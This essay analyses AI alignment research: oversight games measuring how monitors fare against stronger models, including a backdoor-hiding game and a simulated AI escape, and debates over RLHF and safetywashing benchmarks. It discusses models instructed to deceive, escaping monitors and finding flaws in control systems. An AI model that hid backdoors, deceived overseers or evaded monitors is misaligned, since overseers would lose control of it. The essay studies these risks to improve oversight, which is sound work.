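Two sides with equal scores have an even chance of winning, and a Houdini with 400 points more wins 10 games out of 11. The researchers then compared these scores with each model's general ability, measured by a public leaderboard. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model can play at all, rise steadily with general ability, and level off once the model plays perfectly. Results from a simple counting game roughly fit this pattern.

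They used four games to represent oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a killer among them through discussion. In Debate, the debaters are Houdinis and the judge, also a language model, is the Guard. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard inspects it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company, a monitor tries to stop it, and another model decides what happens.

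| Game | As models become more capable | Success of oversight across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Monitors improve, escaping AIs hardly do | 9.4% |

The gap in the last column refers to general ability. Although debate looks by far the best, the fitted trend puts it less than two percentage points above chance, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success generally falls further as the gap widens.

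These figures allow for oversight in stages, in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one and every stage has to succeed. If the two sides of a game improve equally fast and the Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability, a single stage across a 400-point gap in general ability succeeds 50% of the time. Two stages raise this to 58%, because the Guard has a 200-point advantage in each, but four stages lower it to 52%. If the Guard starts with no advantage, a single stage succeeds 9% of the time and two stages only 6%. The hope that each generation can safely align the next therefore depends on finding forms of oversight that favour the overseer.

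Engels and colleagues also calculate what happens when developers have to repeat the process. If each round has a 1% chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of still being in control falls to half after 69 rounds. But there is a 90% chance that the first ten rounds all succeed, so ten successes in a row would be very weak evidence that the process is safe.

The percentages are not forecasts for real AI systems. The researchers told the models to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might be much better at it. The hidden code was often obvious to people, and playing the part of an escaping AI is different from escaping. In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers wrote more working programs, but those programs were no harder to spot. The debate results also depended on the questions, and on one set more capable judges did hardly any better. The figures for staged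 oversight assume that the fitted lines continue and that each stage succeeds or fails independently, but one undetected failure could corrupt every later stage.

Even so, the method gives an estimate of how performance changes as the capability gap between the model and its overseer grows, which a list of RLHF's users does not provide. A developer could run the same games with each new generation of models and check whether the results stay on the predicted line. A drop below the line would be a warning that the technique was failing, even if every company still used it.

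## Whether the requirement pushes safety research toward capability gains

If alignment techniques must not make AI less useful, those that make it more useful are the easiest to justify. Companies will fund them, their inventors can report higher scores, and other researchers will want to extend them. A safeguard that makes a product safer but leaves its usefulness unchanged has none of these attractions. Critics fear that safety research will therefore shift towards work that speeds up AI development, which would leave less time to make more capable systems safe.

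Their worry combines three claims: that requiring competitiveness favours this kind of work, that the work significantly speeds up capability gains as a side effect, and that this speedup does more harm than the work prevents. Each claim needs its own evidence. RLHF clearly makes models more useful, for example, but it added little to AI progress if other researchers were about to develop something equally good.

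A technique that leaves performance unchanged meets Christiano's requirement, but noisy tests can still favour techniques that improve performance. Suppose a developer rejects any technique that lowers a model's measured score, and the measurement has a standard error of 3 points. A technique with no real effect will pass half the time, while one that really adds 5 points will pass about 95% of the time.

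There is little evidence that safety researchers have shifted toward work that advances capabilities. In a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, reported in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, about 70% disagreed with the statement that nobody should do alignment research that might also advance capabilities. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to such work, so it may be more acceptable than people assume, but the survey doesn't show that it is displacing other research.

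*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that people should demand overwhelming evidence before accepting a safety argument for capability work, because money, prestige and publication all reward that work. A commenter who had worked in alignment groups at a university and at DeepMind disagreed about the incentives. In the commenter's experience, alignment researchers feel uneasy about contributing to the danger, and their friends approve of safety work more than capability work.

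### The dispute over RLHF

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Critics of RLHF research hold safety researchers partly responsible for its popularity. GPT-3 had existed since 2020, and the critics think RLHF was the main thing that turned it into a product people wanted. ChatGPT's success then set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

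Christiano defended his work on RLHF in 2023, arguing that developers could have got nearly the same result by training models to imitate good answers, and that someone would have developed RLHF anyway once it became profitable. He attributed ChatGPT's success mostly to its free, convenient chat interface and to a public that hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. OpenAI's finding that people preferred a small RLHF model to the original GPT-3 doesn't refute his argument about imitation, because the original GPT-3 hadn't been trained to imitate good answers.

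He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had put him among the 100 people who did the most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten. He estimated that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

One critic thought the damage was much greater. The two of them eventually agreed that ChatGPT might have added about $10 billion to AI investment, out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, but they drew different conclusions:

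| | Christiano | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of ChatGPT's release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's part in ChatGPT's impact | Small, since imitation would have worked about as well | At least half |

By the critic's figures, RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least 4 to 8 weeks. The critic gave a higher estimate partly because much of the new money would go directly towards AGI and because ChatGPT might have made the race much worse.

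The critic also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that it hardly looked like a viable product. The critic believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another participant replied that poor training was to blame, since the chatbot often repeated itself and earlier models without RLHF did not. A poorly trained chatbot can't show how well the best alternative to RLHF would have worked.

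Christiano gave two main reasons for thinking the early work on RLHF was worthwhile. First, researchers had to make RLHF work before they could try more ambitious methods such as debate, because those also train models on costly human judgments. Second, without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, so progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt later. He expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers had nearly dangerous systems, and he preferred to reach that point without a sudden jump.

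He also conceded that debate and similar methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected before they started working. He said safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else while others developed RLHF. He thought they had probably done more harm by helping to train language models than by developing RLHF.

*Don't accelerate* rejects the argument about abrupt progress, because revealing what a model can already do is one way to advance AI. At first, only a small group of people knew about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason in writing. Once it became public, companies began to train their models to reason this way, and the models became significantly more capable.

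### Whether small gains compound

The same essay argues that a small advance now can have a large effect later. In an exchange below it, one of its defenders gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which then grows by 20% a year. After ten years, the extra investment would be more than $12 billion.

A commenter replied that if the whole field grows exponentially, the discovery saves only the time others would have needed to make the same progress. Suppose the field spends $200 billion a year and that spending also grows by 20% a year. An extra $2 billion puts the field 20 days ahead. Ten years later, the field spends more than $1.2 trillion a year, so an extra $12 billion still puts it only 20 days ahead.

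The result is different if a discovery changes the growth rate. Spending that grows 20% a year takes about 12.6 years to grow tenfold. If a discovery raises the rate to 22%, spending reaches that level in about 11.6 years, a year sooner. A product that drew new companies into the race could have this effect, and estimates of a few weeks would then be far too low. The dispute over RLHF therefore depends more on whether ChatGPT permanently changed how hard companies compete than on how much money it attracted.

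Most safety research probably advances AI capabilities only slightly. A defender of such work guessed that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored their effect on capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%, or at most about five weeks over ten years. Safety researchers are few and aren't trying to speed AI up, and progress also depends on computing power. But a single discovery can matter much more than the average, and critics think RLHF did.

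### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

Developers can also raise a safety score by building a more capable model, without doing any safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this could happen. The title refers to presenting capability progress as safety progress.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, common sense and medicine. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they found the weighted combination of scores that best separated the models. This combination, called the first principal component, accounted for 71% of the variation and served as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical,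 and −100% means they are reversed.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives conversational answers that people would like | 79% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 78% |
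| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids seeking power and doing harm in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, two ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. By that standard, about half the safety benchmarks were hard to distinguish from capability tests. The correlation also depended on the formula used. Two common measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations with accuracy of 96% and 20%. They differ because the first also improves when a model is right more often.

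Ren and colleagues concluded that much research on scalable oversight was repackaged capability work, since researchers often use GPQA and QuALITY to test oversight methods. This goes beyond their evidence. A stronger model will answer more science questions correctly, but researchers can keep the models fixed and test whether an oversight method helps a weak judge reach better answers. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to abandon such controls once a benchmark becomes popular. That is a good reason to distrust a company that advertises its GPQA score as a safety result, but it doesn't show that any oversight method speeds up AI development.

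Later work supports the general warning but makes the individual figures look less certain. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more closely with capability than with other tests of the same property. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, more capable models did worse. Refusal tests were an exception, but models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. The main findings held for models released before and after October 2024. However, tests that used an AI judge ranked models similarly whatever they were supposed to measure, so some correlations may reflect the scoring method.

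Small samples are another problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. The share of safe records that a model recognised as safe correlated at 0.85 with general knowledge across the first nine models, but at only 0.16 across 20. A low correlation doesn't make a measure good, either, because a model that called every record safe would get a perfect score on this one.

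*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several newer tests of AI agents that more capable models misbehave more or are easier to attack. If this holds up, a technique that makes models both safer and more capable could bring back some of the danger it removes.

### Requiring a better balance

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika, who later co-wrote *Safetywashing*, proposed a rule for avoiding capability externalities. Their paper *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* argued that safety research should improve the balance between safety and capability, so that it makes AI safer than ordinary progress would have. It suggested that more cautious researchers also avoid general capability gains altogether.

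Suppose that, across ordinary models, each extra point of capability comes with half a point of safety. Four imaginary techniques that each add 10 points of safety then get different verdicts:

| Change in capability | Safety gain beyond the usual trend | No loss of capability? | Better balance? | Better balance and no capability gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
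| +6 | 7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| +30 | −5 | Yes | No | No |

Under a rule that only forbids capability loss, the technique in the last row passes, although developers would normally get 15 points of safety from that much extra capability. The technique in the first row fails, although it does the most for safety relative to capability. But companies may not use it if customers notice the 4-point loss. Hendrycks and Mazeika also want researchers to reduce the drawbacks of safety features, so their rule and Christiano's requirement often favour the same work. The two differ most on techniques that bring large capability gains.

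Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of neglected safety problems don't require such models, and that safety researchers can use the capabilities others develop. They are also sceptical of groups that trust their own motives and so want to race ahead, since a group can't rely on keeping a large lead.

They recommend using standard benchmarks to test a technique's effect on general capability, but these could miss the kind of effect that critics blame on RLHF. InstructGPT lost points on some benchmarks, so RLHF had no capability externality by those measures, yet products like InstructGPT attracted money and competitors. A test of capability externalities would also have to measure how much a technique increases demand for the model.

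*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes turning the idea into a funding rule. A fund would pay only for projects whose correlation with capability, measured by Ren and colleagues' method, is below a set limit. Such a limit would be hard to apply fairly. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 30% is consistent with a true value anywhere from about −10% to 62%. The method also rates benchmarks rather than the individual projects a fund has to judge. Hendrycks and Mazeika found that better image classifiers tend to be better at detecting anomalies, but that researchers could improve detection without making the classifier more accurate. A strict limit on the benchmark's correlation could exclude a project that did this.

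### The argument for a negative alignment tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax* takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that researchers should look for techniques that make AI both safer and more capable. Developers who don't care about safety have no reason to adopt a technique just because it doesn't make their product worse, but they will adopt one that makes it better. In the best case, a technique would eliminate the risk of human extinction and be so useful that nobody could build competitive AI without it.

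The essay treats safetywashing as a serious concern and doesn't recommend pressing ahead with capabilities before such techniques exist, but it warns that a taboo on useful safety research could backfire. Christiano made a similar point about RLHF. He thought that if safety researchers had avoided it, developers would have patched their models' faults with cruder methods, and alignment researchers would have learned little about making their ideas work in practice. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* makes the commercial case for alignment to policymakers and investors, some of whom associate safety with delay and lost market share.

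RLHF is the essay's main example, since it made GPT-4 both better behaved and far more useful than the same model without it. A commenter objected that human raters reward helpful answers as well as harmless ones. If they rewarded only helpfulness, the model would probably be at least as capable, and it would refuse less. On this view, RLHF has a negative alignment tax compared with a raw language model, but a positive one compared with Christiano's unaligned baseline, the best product a developer could make while ignoring safety.

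Another commenter pointed out that alignment research could improve today's products while safe advanced AI remained harder to build than dangerous AI. A developer may also gain more capability by spending its money on ordinary research. If $10 million adds 2 points of capability when spent on an alignment technique and 5 points when spent on ordinary research, a developer that funds the technique improves its model but ends up 3 points behind an otherwise equal rival that funds ordinary research.

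A negative tax may therefore explain why companies adopt a technique such as RLHF, but we can't infer from it how safe the technique makes their models. The argument is strongest for a technique whose protection can't be separated from its usefulness. If developers can keep the useful part and drop the rest, competition will encourage them to do so.

### Tools for automated research

Automated research makes safety and capability work harder to separate. The agents in Anthropic's experiments looked for training methods that raised alignment scores, and a developer could use the same agents to raise capability scores. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) predicts that automation will accelerate both kinds of work, though perhaps safety less, because safety is harder to measure.

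Progress on alignment could also remove an obstacle to faster AI development. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that developers can't make good use of uncontrollable systems for automated research. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* goes further, arguing that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring advanced AI closer. For instance, tools that show developers what is happening inside a model also help them build the next one.

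In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether to make AI better at the kinds of thinking that alignment research needs. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* warns that many of the same weaknesses hold back alignment and capability research, including poor reasoning about messy concepts and unreliable work where nobody can check the answer. Fixing these weaknesses could speed up both. It also questions whether more skill would be enough, because people would first have to trust the AI to do alignment research honestly.

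A reply below the post argued that the overlap is smaller than it looks. Developers can train AI on mathematics and programming by checking its answers automatically, but they can't do this for moral philosophy. Recording philosophers' discussions as training data might therefore make a model better at philosophy without making it much better at designing AI. The reply also pointed out that companies already spend heavily on making AI good at AI research, so a small safety group could add little. It expressed more concern about skills that companies aren't trying to develop, such as finding flaws in the systems that keep AI under control. A safety group that trained a model in those skills might make a large and dangerous difference.

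Researchers can limit externalities by preferring training data for a narrow skill to a general technique that others could apply widely. Some risk remains, because a company that sees a narrow method succeed may adapt it for other uses. The best defence of work on general research skills is that companies would do it anyway, but that also gives safety researchers less reason to do it.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

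A funder could test whether requiring competitiveness favours capability work by also funding some of the projects it would otherwise reject, then comparing their effects on capabilities and safety with those of the accepted projects. If the accepted projects advanced capabilities more but did not improve safety more, the critics would be right that the requirement selects for capability work.

Measuring an alignment technique's effect on capabilities requires comparing it with a rival method as well as with an unaligned model. For RLHF, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same budget, one with RLHF and one with the best available imitation training, and see which people prefer to use. They would also need to know how soon others would have found the method. If an unconnected group was six months from developing RLHF, publication brought the method itself forward by at most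 six months. An experiment now can compare the products, but it can't recreate the competition among developers in 2022 because today's developers all know about RLHF.

Even with good figures, researchers would still have to judge the effect on risk. If each extra year of preparation lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points, losing eight weeks adds about 0.3 points, and early work on RLHF was worthwhile only if it reduced the risk by more than that. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either effect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that lost time matters because, if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work before a more capable one replaces it.

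Funders can change how they apply the requirement before settling all this. In the earlier example, a technique with no real effect failed half the time because developers rejected any measured drop. If the test had nine times as many questions, its standard error would fall from 3 points to 1, and developers could accept any measured drop of up to 2 points. A technique with no effect on scores would then pass about 98% of the time, almost as often as one that raises them by 5 points. A technique that lowers scores by 4 points would pass only about 2% of the time.

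Among techniques that meet the requirement, a funder could rank projects only by how much safer they make AI than ordinary progress would, and give no credit for higher capability. Researchers could then require that a technique not seriously reduce capability, without rewarding techniques that increase it. This works less well inside a company, which will still prefer a technique that improves its product because customers pay for improvements.
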